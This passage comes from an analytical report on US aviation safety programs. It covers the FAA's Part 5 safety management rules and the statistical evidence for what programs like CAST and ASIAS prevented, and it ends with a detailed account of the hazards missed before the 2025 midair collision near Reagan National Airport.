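A company that receives a hazard notice may not have to act on it either. Companies covered by Part 5 must investigate the notices they receive, but the rule doesn't cover companies whose only approval is for a modification to an existing aircraft design. In the FAA's example, the maker of the warning system holds that kind of approval, so unless it has others, Part 5 doesn't require it to investigate. Separate rules do require certain defects to be reported to the FAA.

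The duty also weakens confidentiality. The law protects safety information from public release if a company sends it to the FAA voluntarily, but not if the company must notify the FAA because the agency could fix the hazard. The FAA would still remove trade secrets. A cargo airline association warned that the duty could make people less willing to report. Companies may respond by describing hazards to the FAA as briefly as they can, which would make the hazards harder to fix.

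### Paperwork and silence

Part 5 requires companies to keep records of their risk decisions for as long as the risk control remains relevant. They must also keep records of assurance work for at least five years and of hazard notices for at least two. Without these records, nobody could check what a company had decided or why. But a company can produce them without making anything safer, particularly if it buys a ready-made manual. AVweb notes that small operators often rely on consultants. The FAA lets consultants design an SMS and run parts of it, but the accountable executive can't delegate their own role.

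The speed of decisions is a better sign that a system is working. One participant in the FAA's voluntary program said managers now acted on high-risk problems within hours and on low-risk ones in less than 90 days. This is one company's account of itself, but an inspector could check such a claim by comparing the date of each report with the date of any change that followed.

The system also fails if managers discourage reports. Part 5 requires a confidential channel that employees can use "without concern of reprisal", while still allowing companies to punish wilful misconduct. In a company with four pilots, everyone can probably guess who reported a hazard. The FAA acknowledges this difficulty and tells small companies to adopt formal policies on confidentiality. Such a policy may prevent open punishment, but it won't do much to stop an owner from showing annoyance when a report leads to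 a cancelled tour.

Companies that both design and build an aircraft type must send the FAA a summary of their employees' reports every six months. Some commenters feared that employees would withhold concerns if a regulator might read them. An association of parts makers asked what the FAA was supposed to do with the summaries, since the law gives the agency no further instructions. The FAA answered that the law requires it to collect the summaries and protects them from public release.

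Part 5 also requires a code of ethics stating that safety is the organisation's highest priority. NBAA objected that a company's highest priority is to stay in business by maximising profit, balanced against appropriate control of risk. This describes how companies make decisions more honestly than most codes of ethics do. The FAA replied that safety must not be compromised when it conflicts with other considerations, but that companies can't eliminate risk and should reduce it to acceptable levels. Each company decides what is acceptable, so the code does little to settle how it should weigh safety against profit.

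### Flexible duties are hard to inspect

Part 5 is performance-based, meaning it mostly sets out what companies' processes must achieve and lets companies choose the methods. The FAA argues that companies are closest to the hazards and know the most about their own operations. No regulator could write a rule for every unmarked power line, and a two-helicopter company doesn't need the software that a large airline uses. The NTSB agreed that the framework was flexible enough for small operators.

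Groups representing small operators said the rule was too prescriptive and had been designed for large airlines, while manufacturers' groups and others found parts of it vague, such as the duty to notify others of hazards and the requirement to designate "sufficient management personnel". Commenters also said that the FAA's inspectors were too few, poorly trained and inconsistent in interpreting its guidance. One commenter objected that nothing in the FAA's accident descriptions showed that an SMS would have saved any of the single-pilot operators. The FAA exempted some single-pilot operators from several requirements, including the confidential reporting system.

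The FAA said it was training its inspectors and updating their guidance. It also reduced initial checks. The final rule dropped a proposed requirement that airlines submit the changes to their systems for the agency's acceptance. Charter and air tour operators need only declare that they comply, and the FAA then checks them during its normal inspections. Manufacturers, however, need the FAA to approve their plans.

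An inspector can easily check whether a pilot has 1,500 hours of flying time, but it is much harder to judge whether one low pass in 1,000 is a reasonable estimate. If the company followed its own process, the inspector has little to cite against it. Inspectors are in a stronger position when they hold companies to their own records. If the notebook sets a limit of 1% on tours through the canyon and the tracks show 6%, the inspector can ask what the owner did about it without being an expert on power lines. That works only if companies write down specific limits, and Part 5 gives a company that expects trouble a reason to keep its limits vague.

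The FAA estimated that developing and running the new safety management systems would cost $47.4 million a year, but it gave no figure for the benefits or for the cost of fixing the hazards that companies would find.

### One system for the FAA

The FAA also runs air traffic control, so it has to manage its own hazards as well as supervise other organisations. Its offices already had safety management systems, but they didn't always measure risk in the same way. Under an order on risk management, a team drawn from several offices uses the FAA's common risk matrices by default. An office dealing with a problem that affects only itself may use its own method, so two offices could give similar hazards different ratings.

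On 27 January 2026 the FAA announced what it called the largest reorganisation in its history. According to FAA (2026), a new office will lead a single SMS for the whole agency, combining work previously done by five separate parts of the agency. The NTSB's report on the Potomac collision, dated the same day, lists shortcomings in safety assurance and risk management at both the FAA and the Army.

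A shared system should make it easier to compare risks and to spot a hazard that neither of two offices treats as its own responsibility. It won't by itself resolve disputes over who pays for the fix. Part 5 requires an airline to give one executive control of operations, money and staff, but it doesn't apply to the FAA. The air traffic organisation remains a separate part of the agency, and the FAA didn't say in its announcement whether the new safety office could order it to act.

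## What the programs can be shown to have prevented

Nobody can observe an accident that a program prevented. An airline or regulator can at best show that it found a hazard, acted on it and then saw less of it. The public record has few complete examples of this, so most of the debate is about how much of the enormous fall in the accident rate the programs caused.

### What counts as a documented catch

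A documented catch needs three things:

- Someone found the hazard in data from flights that did not end in an accident.
- Someone took corrective action on a known date.
- The precursor became less frequent afterwards.

To show that a program prevented harm, a case needs evidence that the hazard was found before it caused a crash. Otherwise, the case is an ordinary lesson from a crash. It also needs the date of the action, to check whether the improvement began earlier, and a later measurement, to check whether anything improved after the organisation acted.

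A case can meet all three conditions and still mislead. Suppose an airline flies to 50 airports and makes 500 approaches a month at each. The true rate of unstable approaches is 30 per 1,000 everywhere, so each airport should have about 15 a month. By chance alone, the worst airport each month will typically have about 24, or 48 per 1,000. The airline sends its pilots a warning about that airport, and the next month the count drops back to around 15. This drop of more than a third would have happened without the warning, even though the warning appears to have caused it. To rule out chance, the airline needs several months of data from before the warning, or a comparison with airports where it did nothing.

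### The cases that come closest

These five cases come closest to the standard, and each falls short somewhere:

| Case | Found without an accident? | Dated action? | Later fall in the precursor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| False terrain warnings | Yes, from voluntary safety programs | Two CAST safety enhancements, no dates given | Fewer reported false alerts, no rates given |
| Landing on a taxiway, 2017 | Yes, from the crew's report | A quick fix, no exact date given | No count given |
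| Glare from a solar plant | Yes, from pilots' reports to NASA | The plant moved its mirrors, no date given | Fewer complaints, no rate given |
| Exceedances traced to flight instructors | Yes, from flight recordings | None given | None given |
| Turbulence injuries | No, from accidents | Projects began in 2003 | CAST reported a lower accident rate |

The best example is terrain warning systems, which sometimes sounded when the aircraft was in no danger, and pilots were starting to take them less seriously. FAA officials say that ASIAS learned of this from voluntary programs and identified what was triggering the false alerts. CAST then adopted two safety enhancements, and reports of false alerts fell. The FAA doesn't say whether this work grew out of the early ASIAS study of false warnings in northern California.

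False alarms were a real hazard, since a pilot who has heard twenty of them may hesitate at a true one. But the FAA measured success by the number of alerts pilots reported, and a pilot who has started ignoring alerts may also stop reporting them. Counting alerts in flight recordings would avoid this problem.

In the taxiway case, an airline crew landed at an airport without a control tower after lining up with the only lights they could see, which belonged to a taxiway. A flooded electrical box had put out the runway lights. The crew reported their mistake through their company's Aviation Safety Action Program and explained it freely, and the hazard was soon gone. There is no need for a before-and-after rate here, because a repaired box either works or doesn't. It is harder to know what the program added, since someone would probably have noticed a dark runway fairly soon, though perhaps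 only after another crew had landed in the wrong place.

Turbulence does not meet the first condition, because CAST's analysts started from accidents between 1983 and 1999. It is included because it is the only case with both a start date and a published rate.

AeroSafety World published a chart of turbulence accidents per million flight hours from 1982 to 2007, and wrote that CAST's projects appeared to have reduced such accidents. The projects covered ways of avoiding turbulence, better information about it, pilot training and cabin procedures.

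These accidents are also common enough to measure. *Safer Skies Position Report* (Duke, 2003), an article for the airline pilots' union, counted 60 in five years, or 12 a year. If the true rate stayed at 12, only about one year in 22 would have six or fewer. But traffic fell after September 2001, and the chart has no comparison group of airlines that did not change their procedures.

Better evidence probably exists but has not been published. Slides on ICAO's website list the precursors that ASIAS tracks for CAST, including terrain warnings, collision-avoidance alerts, unstable approaches, stall warnings and steep banks. The slides match some of these precursors to specific safety enhancements, such as low-airspeed alerts. By 2018 CAST had adopted more than 100 enhancements, and the FAA says the latest 22 came from ASIAS data. CAST could publish dated rates from before and after several of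 these enhancements without naming an airline. Until it does, the small number of documented cases in which a program caught a hazard before a crash is only weak evidence that such cases are rare, but outsiders have no good reason to assume they are common.

### Where the 83% figure comes from

CAST's best-known result is an 83% fall in the risk of dying on a US airline flight. The figure appears in the nomination that won CAST the 2008 Collier Trophy, an American aviation award. NASA's *Aviation Safety Takes Center Stage* reports that the nomination compared 2008 with a decade earlier and was submitted by the Air Transport Association, the airlines' trade group. The association's members were helping to run CAST, so they were in effect nominating themselves.

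The FAA later repeated the figure as a fall in fatality risk from 1998 to 2008. Its explanation of the cause has been more cautious than the nomination's. In a document published by NHTSA (2016), the US road safety agency, the FAA credits CAST "along with new aircraft, regulations, and other activities".

Several other figures describe roughly the same period:

| Reported fall | Measure | Period | Modelled or observed |
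|---|---|---|---|
| 73% | Fatality risk | Measures in place by 2007, applied to accidents of 1987–2000 | Modelled |
| 74% | Fatality risk | Measures expected by 2020 | Modelled |
| About 65% | Fatal accident rate | September 1997 to September 2007 | Observed |
| 82% | Fatal accident rate, five-year average | 1996 to 2007 | Observed |
| 83% | Fatality risk | 1998 to 2008 | Presented as observed |

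The modelled 73% also dates from before 2007. Duke reported it in 2003 as a prediction for 48 enhancements, only 23 of which were then complete. In its own slides, the Commercial Aviation Safety Team distinguished the projected 74% from the 82% fall in the actual accident rate.

The model may also overstate how well the measures work, because CAST's experts judged them against much the same accidents they had used to choose them. A fairer test would use only accidents that happened after the experts had finalized their scores.

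The observed figures disagree partly because they were calculated differently. The 65% comes from Occupational Health & Safety's *Fatal Airplane Crashes Drop 65 Percent* (2007), which also gives rates of about one fatal accident in 2 million departures in 1997 and one in 4.5 million in 2007. That works out to a fall of about 56%. The US Department of Transportation's *Percentage of Performance Targets Met or Not Met* gives the same 2007 rate, a three-year average of 0.022 per 100,000 departures, against a target of 0.010. The rate had been as low as 0.017 in 2005. CAST used a five-year average and a different starting point. The official count also included people struck by propellers on the ground, whom CAST may have left out.

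On the government's measure, then, CAST's members missed the original goal of cutting the fatal accident rate by 80%. But fatality risk still fell a lot, and that result doesn't depend on picking 2008. According to ICAO's *Fatality Risk Overview*, a set of CAST slides, accidents from 1987 to 2000 killed the equivalent of 43.9 full planeloads of people in about 118 million flights, or 0.37 planeloads per million flights. CAST's later chart gives 13.9 planeloads for 2000 to 2022. Assuming nine million flights a year, that is about 0.07 per million, a fall of 82%.

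The comparison is rough, because both periods include the year 2000 and the number of flights is an estimate. However, it still holds if the later period is extended to include 2025, when the midair collision near Washington in January and the crash of an MD-11 freighter in Kentucky in November each killed everyone on board. Those accidents add two planeloads, but the rate stays at about 0.07 per million flights if no other US airline accident added much.

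### Much of the fall came before the remedies

CAST's first analysis team delivered its report in November 1998. Duke lists 16 fatal airline accidents in fiscal years 1994 to 1996, the baseline for the goal, and six in fiscal years 1998 to 2000. Most of this drop therefore came before CAST could have changed much. Loss of control killed more people than any other type of accident in those years, but Duke wrote in 2003 that CAST had put "precious few" measures against it into practice.

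CAST's defenders can reply that airlines didn't wait for the official completion dates. Some of CAST's terrain measures came from earlier work by the Flight Safety Foundation, and airlines may well have started on them before CAST existed. If so, CAST can't take all the credit for them.

Luck probably explains some of the early drop in accidents. If the true risk and the traffic had been the same in both periods, there would have been about a 3% chance of six or fewer of the 22 accidents happening in the later one. Chance alone would therefore be an unlikely explanation if the baseline had been an ordinary three years. But the White House set the goal because of a run of crashes, and an unusually bad run is usually followed by something closer to normal.

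ASIAS began only in October 2007, so a fall between 1998 and 2008 is almost no evidence of the value of pooled flight data. Even if CAST had caused the whole 83% fall, most of that fall would be evidence that a joint team can learn from crashes more efficiently than regulators did before.

The years after 2007 are better evidence for the newer programs. FAA's *Aircraft Certification by the Numbers* describes a ten-year period in which US airlines made 90 million flights with one fatality. At the official 2007 rate, that many flights would have included about 20 fatal accidents. Some of those would have involved cargo aircraft or people on the ground, which the FAA seems not to count. But even if only ten were comparable, the chance of having one or none would be about 1 in 2,000. Flying had become safer as ASIAS and safety management systems spread. Airlines also bought newer aircraft and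 changed pilot training in those years, so this still doesn't show which change was responsible.

### How much one crash changes a low rate

Suppose a country's airlines make ten million flights a year, and the true risk is one fatal crash per 50 million flights. Over five years, the expected number of crashes is λ = 1. If crashes occur independently, the Poisson distribution gives the chance of exactly k crashes:

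P(k) = e^(−λ) × λ^k ÷ k!

| Crashes in five years | Chance | Apparent rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | Zero |
| 1 | 37% | One per 50 million flights, the true rate |
| 2 or more | 26% | At least double the true rate |

Even when safety has not changed, an official who relies on five years of data has only a 37% chance of seeing the true rate. In its review of 2024, IATA (2025), the airlines' international trade association, reported that North America's fatality risk had been zero since 2020. The Washington collision had ended that run by the time the review came out in February 2025. The years at zero and the collision don't reveal much about the underlying risk.

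The effect of a crash on the safety record also depends on the measure. If ten million flights were added to the FAA's 90 million flights with one fatality, and one of the added flights crashed and killed all 64 people on board an airliner, fatal accidents would double from one to two and deaths on board would rise from one to 65. But the highest fatal accident rate consistent with the record, using a 95% interval, would rise only from about one per 16 million flights to one per 14 million. The crash would be a disaster, but it should change an analyst's estimate of the risk much less than a reader of the headlines would expect.

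One or two accidents have often decided whether the government met its safety targets. In 2006 the FAA's target was 0.018 fatal accidents per 100,000 departures, and FlightGlobal reported that crashes at Chicago Midway and Lexington left the rate at 0.020. That rate was a three-year average covering about 35 million flights, so the agency missed its target by less than one accident. The 2004 target had allowed three fatal accidents, and two occurred, according to Defense Daily's *To make an intractable problem go away*.

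In fiscal 2008 the FAA switched to measuring deaths per 100 million people on board. The FAA's *FY09 Portfolio of Goals* gives a ceiling of 8.7 for that year and a preliminary actual figure of 0.4. The new measure reflects passengers' risk better but varies more from year to year. In fiscal 2018, one person died against a ceiling of 55, according to the US Department of Transportation (2018). The Washington collision killed 67 people, including three in the helicopter. Even if US airlines had carried a billion people in the year of the collision, the rate would have been 6.7, well above the FAA's goal of reaching roughly half the 2008 ceiling by 2025.

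### Sixty years of falling death rates

Longer periods and more countries reduce the noise. Arnold Barnett of MIT and Jan Reig Torra, then a student there, calculated the chance that a passenger boarding a flight anywhere in the world would die. AFP's *Flying's never been safer, says MIT study* (2024) gives their results:

| Period | Boardings per passenger death |
|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 350,000 |
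| 2008–2017 | 7.9 million |
| 2018–2022 | 13.7 million |

Flying became about 39 times safer, and MIT News' *Study* describes safety as doubling every decade. Measured between the midpoints of these periods, the risk halved about every nine years up to 2008–2017 and about every nine and a half years after that. The latest period includes both Boeing 737 MAX crashes.

The trend seems to have continued into 2025. Airbus counts more than five billion passengers that year. The Washington collision and the Boeing 787 crash in June killed 305 people on board airliners, about one for every 16 million passengers. The true risk was somewhat higher, because this figure leaves out turboprops and other aircraft that Airbus doesn't track.

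Most of the programs in this history did not exist for the first half of the period. If they had added a large benefit on top of everything else, the decline should have become steeper as they spread, but these figures don't show that.

A good reply to this is that progress normally gets harder. The fatal accident rate for jets fell by more than 85% between 1959 and 1969, partly because the worst problems were the easiest to fix. Radar, jet engines and warning systems could each be introduced only once. Without something new, the decline might have slowed, and the programs may have kept it going. A steady trend is consistent with this explanation and with the programs having achieved very little, so it can't show which is true.

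The world figures give a rough limit on how much of the 83% fall in US risk can be credited to CAST. If US risk would have halved between 1998 and 2008 without CAST, in line with the rest of the world, it would have fallen from 100 to 50. It actually fell to 17. CAST, good luck and anything else specific to the United States would then explain the remaining 33 points. CAST's share could be larger if its measures also contributed to the worldwide fall, since other countries adopted some of them.

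Flying became safer in poorer countries. Barnett and Reig Torra put countries into three groups by safety record, and deaths per boarding also roughly halved in the most dangerous group in 2018–2022. Airlines there buy many of the same aircraft as other airlines, but they probably have weaker reporting and monitoring programs. This suggests that equipment matters a lot, although safer airlines from elsewhere may also have taken over some of the traffic.

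### Equipment, aircraft and training

Terrain warnings are the strongest rival explanation. In December 1974, weeks after the TWA crash near Dulles, the FAA ordered airlines to install an early version. After an American Airlines crash near Cali, Colombia, a 2000 rule required a better system that compares the aircraft's position with a map of the ground. Congress required collision-avoidance equipment after an airliner and a small aircraft collided over Cerritos, California, in 1986. These requirements all came from the older method of making rules after a crash.

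It is also hard to divide the credit between safety measures. Terrain warning systems come first on Duke's list of the enhancements that CAST had completed by 2003, which also includes routine monitoring of flight recordings. If terrain crashes disappear after airlines adopt both, the accident count can't show how much each contributed. The case for crediting the warning system is stronger, because it acts in the last seconds before this kind of crash, and airlines had no fatal terrain accidents in the five years that Duke reviewed.

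The United States also had advantages before CAST existed. TR News attributed the country's low number of terrain crashes partly to complete radar coverage, low-altitude warnings for controllers and mandatory warning equipment in aircraft. From 1988 to 1997, the United States and Canada lost 0.5 jets per million departures, compared with 1.4 worldwide.

Airbus gives figures for the effect of better aircraft. The third generation of jets, which introduced electronic displays and navigation computers, had an 87% lower rate of fatal terrain accidents than the second. The fourth generation has computerised controls that stop pilots from exceeding certain limits. Compared with the third, it has a 91% lower rate of fatal loss-of-control accidents and a 60% lower rate of runway excursions, in which an aircraft leaves the runway.

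Airbus sells fourth-generation jets, so it has a commercial interest in this comparison, and other differences between the generations could explain some of the result. Newer aircraft tend to belong to richer airlines with better training and more thorough monitoring, and the generations flew in different decades. Still, the biggest improvement was in the type of accident the new controls were designed to prevent, which suggests that the controls helped. Better-run airlines alone would probably have reduced the different types more evenly.

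Replacing old aircraft can lower the overall rate a lot even if nobody flies more carefully. Over the past ten years, the fatal accident rate was 0.14 per million flights for the third generation and 0.04 for the fourth. If a fleet went from all third-generation jets to 59% fourth-generation, its expected rate would be:

0.41 × 0.14 + 0.59 × 0.04 = 0.08 per million flights

If the whole difference between the generations is due to the aircraft, the change of aircraft alone accounts for a fall of about 42%.

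Training and regulation changed as well. Duke asked whether the credit belonged to teamwork training for crews, new ways of qualifying pilots, observers in cockpits, data programs or CAST itself, and he left the question open. In 1997 the FAA moved commuter aircraft with 10 to 30 seats onto the stricter rules for large airlines. FAA researchers who studied 40 years of accidents noted that nobody had previously quantified the gains from technology and regulation. The data programs were one of many changes, and their effect is harder to isolate than that of a warning system because they work through other measures. For example, flight recordings might reveal a problem that better training then fixes, and both would deserve some credit.

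### What studies have found, and what a better one would do

Comparing organisations with and without a program should be more informative than comparing one decade with another. In a 2012 review for the Australian Transport Safety Bureau, Matthew Thomas found little good empirical research on safety management systems. Some studies reported lower accident rates at organisations with certified systems, but their findings differed on which parts of a system helped. Much of the research concerned workplace injuries, which may have little to do with whether aircraft crash.

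A comparison like this also has a selection problem. Companies that adopt a system early may already have careful managers and plenty of money, in which case they would have fewer accidents even without the system.

Random assignment would solve the selection problem, but it is rare. Regulators don't want to tell passengers that their airline is in the group without a safety program, and ICAO's standards leave governments little freedom to exempt half their airlines. A trial would also be small, since the United States had only 70 scheduled airlines when the deadline for safety management systems passed in 2018, and a few of them made most of the flights. Airlines share what they learn, so the comparison group would pick up some of the benefits. Even a randomized trial would have to measure precursors, because accidents are so rare.

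It is easier to randomise when airlines start than whether they do. An airline can't train every pilot in the same month, so it could draw lots for the order. Researchers can also use differences in timing that arise without a lottery. Suppose two groups of pilots start getting feedback from their flight recordings a year apart. The figures below are invented and show unstable approaches per 1,000:

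| Group | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, feedback from January 2028 | 30 | 24 | 22 |
| B, feedback from January 2029 | 32 | 30 | 24 |

In 2028 the rate falls by 6 per 1,000 in group A, which receives feedback. It falls by 2 in group B, which doesn't, perhaps because of better weather. The estimated effect of feedback is therefore 6 − 2 = 4 per 1,000. In 2029 the groups swap roles, and the estimate is again 4. A coincidence would have to happen twice, at the right time in each group, to produce this pattern.

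The method assumes that the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. It can also underestimate the effect of feedback in the second year if feedback takes time to work, because group B's gain is measured against group A, which would still be improving.

Flight data monitoring is also hard to evaluate because the program itself produces the data needed to measure its effect. An airline that starts monitoring in 2028 usually has no exceedance rate for 2027 to compare against. It could collect recordings for six months before giving pilots any feedback, though it would have to act if it found something dangerous. Researchers could instead use radar tracks, which show speed and descent for airlines with and without a program.

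The 2027 deadline for commuter, on-demand and air tour operators is a good opportunity for this kind of study because these companies will adopt safety management systems at different times, but accident counts alone probably won't be enough. Suppose these operators have 60 accidents a year, half the operators adopt a year before the rest, and the system prevents one accident in five. Researchers would expect 24 accidents among the early adopters and 30 among the others that year, a difference that chance could easily produce or hide. They would need about twelve years of such data for an 80% chance of detecting the effect, but they would have only one year.

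Researchers could get an answer sooner by studying precursors, but many small aircraft have no suitable recorder. Tracking data could partly make up for this by showing how often each operator's aircraft flew too low or approached too fast, including before the operator adopted a system. Researchers would still need to know when each operator actually began using its system, which may be long after it declared that it complied.

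## Hazards the programs missed

A safety program can miss a hazard because nobody acts on the warnings it has collected, or because the hazard causes a crash before producing many warnings. The January 2025 collision near Washington's Reagan National Airport, which killed 67 people, is an example of the first. The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346, are mostly an example of the second, although some people at Boeing had reason to worry before either crash.

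### A helicopter route under an approach path

On the evening of 29 January 2025, a PSA Airlines regional jet from Wichita was about to land at Reagan National when it collided with an Army Black Hawk helicopter over the Potomac River. All 64 people on the jet and all three on the helicopter died.

The helicopter was flying along Route 4, one of several routes on the FAA's chart for helicopter pilots. The route followed the river's east bank, opposite the airport, with a maximum altitude of 200 feet. Airliners approaching runway 33 cross the same bank just before they land. The NTSB calculated that a helicopter at 200 feet over the bank would pass only about 75 feet below an airliner on the normal descent path. If the helicopter strayed farther over the water, the gap would be smaller.

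Several Army pilots thought that the 200-foot limit kept them clear of airliners, but the FAA had not designed the route to do that. Controllers mainly relied on visual separation, in which they point out an airliner and the helicopter pilot confirms seeing it and then becomes responsible for avoiding it. Relying on pilots to see and avoid other aircraft had also failed to prevent the 1956 collision over the Grand Canyon.

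In *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, Homendy describes how it failed again. One controller was handling both airliners and helicopters, and had asked the jet's crew to switch to runway 33. He told the helicopter crew about the jet, but poor radio reception cut out the word "circling", which would have told them that the jet was turning towards the other runway. The helicopter's instructor said he had the jet in sight. Five aircraft were approaching from the south in the dark, and the NTSB thinks he was probably looking at the wrong one. When the controller told the crew to pass behind the jet, someone in the helicopter was pressing a transmit button, which blocked those words.

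The aircraft collided at 278 feet, above the helicopter's altitude limit. The helicopter's altimeters probably read about 100 feet too low, so its crew would have believed they were within the limit.

### What the records contained

After the crash, analysts at ASIAS, the pooled data program, searched radar records of 944,179 airline takeoffs and landings at the airport. The NTSB set their results beside other records of airliners and helicopters coming close to each other:

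| Record | Period | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Within one nautical mile and 400 feet vertically, by radar | October 2021 to December 2024 | 15,214, or 1.6% of operations |
| Within 1,500 feet and 200 feet vertically, by radar | October 2021 to December 2024 | 85, or 0.009% of operations |
| Cockpit warnings to look for a helicopter | 2021 to 2024 | 5,328 |
| Cockpit instructions to climb or descend because of a helicopter | 2021 to 2024 | 78 |
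| Close calls in airline pilots' voluntary reports | February 2020 to October 2024 | 85 of 16,116 reports |
| Close calls in controllers' compulsory reports | March 2013 to March 2024 | 90 of 172,518 reports |

The 85 reports from pilots and the 85 closest radar encounters come from different sources and cover different periods, so the matching numbers are a coincidence. The NTSB's report gives the closest encounters as 0.004% of operations, but the correct figure from its own counts is 0.009%, or about one in 11,000.

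Most of the 15,214 encounters were probably legal and uneventful. Radar doesn't show whether the helicopter pilot could see the airliner, and a helicopter 350 feet below and half a mile to the side may pose no danger. The 85 closest encounters are stronger evidence of a hazard.

A rough calculation shows why. Suppose a jet and a helicopter touch if their centres pass within 75 feet sideways and 20 feet vertically. If chance alone decided how close the aircraft came in those 85 encounters, the share ending in a collision would be:

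(75 ÷ 1,500) × (20 ÷ 200) = 1 in 200

With 85 encounters in 39 months, the airport would have a collision about once every eight years. This estimated rate is surely too high, because pilots who see each other turn away, and helicopters on the route normally stay below the airliners. The FAA first published the route chart in 1986, and no airliner had collided with a helicopter there before 2025. But even one-tenth of that rate would mean a collision every 22 million takeoffs and landings, from a single hazard at a single airport. US airlines had recently made 90 million flights with one death from all causes.

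The written reports also described the problem. In April 2024 an airline pilot told NASA about a collision-avoidance alert during an approach along the river. A helicopter was about 300 feet below, and no controller had mentioned it. The pilot asked for better separation between that approach and the helicopters. That approach was to a different runway from the one in the crash, runway 33, but others had reported close calls on the approach to runway 33 as well.

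### Why national monitoring missed it

Airliners carry equipment that warns of nearby aircraft. It first gives a traffic advisory, which tells the pilots to look for the other aircraft. If the danger grows, it gives a resolution advisory, which tells them to climb or descend.

From February 2020 to February 2025, the area near Reagan National had 13.9 resolution advisories per 10,000 flights, against a national average of 21.7. This made the airport look safer than average, but the measure excluded the height at which Route 4 crossed the approach to runway 33. The equipment suppresses resolution advisories when a descending aircraft is below 900 feet, partly because pilots near an airport would otherwise get many needless instructions. ASIAS had detected some collision risk around bridges further from the airport, where aircraft were high enough to set off these alerts.

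Traffic advisories continue at lower altitudes. The jet's crew received one about 20 seconds before the collision, but they were trained not to manoeuvre in response to an advisory alone. About half the airliners using the airport did not record these advisories for later analysis, so the pooled data were weakest for the closest encounters.

National analyses also combined all of an airport's traffic. Only about 7% of landings used Runway 33 when aircraft were arriving from the south. One Army pilot estimated that he had flown Route 4 about 200 times and met traffic for that runway fewer than ten times. If 1,000 of an airport's 300,000 yearly operations involved this combination of runway and helicopter traffic, and ten brought aircraft dangerously close, the rate would be one in 100 for that combination but one in 30,000 for the whole airport.

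The FAA had a system that used radar to identify risky encounters without waiting for a cockpit alert. Between June 2022 and May 2025, a period that includes the four months after the crash, it flagged 874 encounters around the airport. FAA reviewers classed none of them as near midair collisions. According to the NTSB, the reviewers mostly checked whether anyone had broken a rule, and did not normally look for voluntary reports of the same event. A helicopter pilot who had accepted responsibility for avoiding an airliner could pass very close to it without breaking a rule.

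Other organisations saw even less. PSA had a safety management system, but the ASIAS data it received was three to six months late and did not include the FAA's radar-based encounter records. Its main concern about the airport was errors on the ground. Most helicopter operators never learned that their helicopters had set off alerts in airliners. When one operator found out, it changed its procedures.

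That example suggests that some of the remedies might have been cheap. It also shows that the alerts could have misled investigators. In a separate set of 366 resolution advisories near the airport, analysts could confidently identify the other aircraft in 123 cases. It was a helicopter in 56 of those cases, but nearly all of these helicopters belonged to police or medical operators, not the Army.

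### The controllers who saw the danger

In 2013 a military helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided in about the same place as the 2025 crash. Controllers at the airport formed a working group, which proposed moving Route 4 east, over a motorway. Members recalled suggesting this again in later years. One said the group was told that the route had to stay for reasons of government continuity or security. The NTSB could not find any records of the requests or the FAA's answers.

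In 2022 the group made a less ambitious proposal. It used encounters flagged by the FAA's radar system to choose three "hotspots" to mark on the helicopter chart as a warning to pilots. One was where Route 4 passed under the approach to runway 33. The FAA refused because it used the term for places on the ground and its chart specification didn't allow hotspots in the air. It did adopt the group's changes to the boundaries of helicopter zones, which came from a review of noise complaints.

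The radar system had therefore done much of its job. National reviewers found no near collisions in the encounters it flagged, but local controllers used its reports to identify the place where the crash later happened. But the controllers had no authority to change the chart, and no right to a reasoned answer from anyone who could change it.

An FAA order also required managers to review helicopter charts every year, but the agency could not produce any record of these reviews for the Washington chart. The NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* lists the FAA's decision to place a helicopter route so close to an approach path first in the probable cause, followed by the agency's failures to review the routes and data and to act on recommendations.

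Fear of reporting may have played a part, though the evidence is mixed. A former quality-control specialist at the tower told the NTSB that managers discouraged reports because the reports made the tower "look bad", and that she suffered retaliation for raising concerns. Other controllers said they felt comfortable reporting. The FAA had enough reports to recognise the risk even without hers.

### What the Army didn't record

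The Army had much less information about its own helicopters. Defence Department policy required it to analyse flight recordings, but an Army official said the department had declined to fund the program. An earlier attempt had stalled during procurement. The Army used operational data from its Black Hawks only for maintenance.

Radar records analysed after the crash covered 523 helicopter flights on the northern part of Route 4 over 13 months. About half of the flights exceeded the altitude limit at least once. The NTSB thinks Army analysts with a monitoring program would probably have noticed this and tried to find out why. They might then have discovered that the normal error in a Black Hawk's altimeters was too large for a route with so little room above it.

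Voluntary reports did not fill the gap. The Army's near-miss system contained 24 events from October 2019 to February 2025, none of them near Reagan National. Pilots in the brigade that flew the helicopter filed no hazard reports in the year before the crash. Until shortly before the crash, the brigade had one full-time safety manager for five battalions, who spent only half his time on flight safety. With so few reports, the Army could easily have concluded that its flights were safe.

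### Would other airports have raised the same alarm?

Investigators know which records to search after a crash, but an analyst in 2024 did not yet know. The airline pilots' 85 reports of close calls with helicopters were about one in 190 of their reports about this airport, and the controllers' 90 were about one in 1,900 of theirs. Even an analyst who read all of them might have thought another problem was more urgent.

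A fair way to test a warning measure is to set a threshold that would have flagged Reagan National and count how many other airports it would also have flagged. The rate of resolution advisories does badly on this test. Reagan National ranked 114th out of 257 airports, though the NTSB doesn't say whether the ranking starts with the highest or lowest rate. The threshold would also have flagged at least 113 other airports if the highest came first, or 143 if the lowest did.

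Radar counts of close encounters would probably do better, but nobody can test this without comparable figures for other airports. The FAA had no standard definition of a close encounter. Price (2026), the head of the NTSB's data group, says in the presentation *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* that even the estimates made after the crash conflicted.

Suppose a radar-based alarm flagged 5% of the 257 airports, or about 13, and only one had a serious problem. Twelve false alarms out of 13 would be a terrible record if the FAA closed a route after every alarm, but a reasonable one if it sent a small team to look at the charts and talk to controllers, because a review requires much less evidence than a closure.

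They could also have started with the charts. The FAA had nine helicopter charts, eight of them for areas around the busiest airports. Most routes on these had no published altitude. The published altitudes were above 1,000 feet, except on some routes near Los Angeles and those around Washington. A reviewer looking for published low routes that crossed an approach path would have had few to check and needed no data on near misses. Routes where controllers assign the altitude would have taken longer to check.

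Analysts who were watching national averages can therefore reasonably say that the hazard was clear only in hindsight. That defence is much weaker for the officials who received the controllers' proposals, because the controllers had already identified the place and explained the danger.

### What has changed since the collision

The NTSB made 50 recommendations, including 33 to the FAA. Three of them deal directly with the failures in the data:

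- The FAA should define a close encounter objectively and publish a database of where they happen.
- It should promptly tell the operators involved in near midair collisions and resolution advisories.
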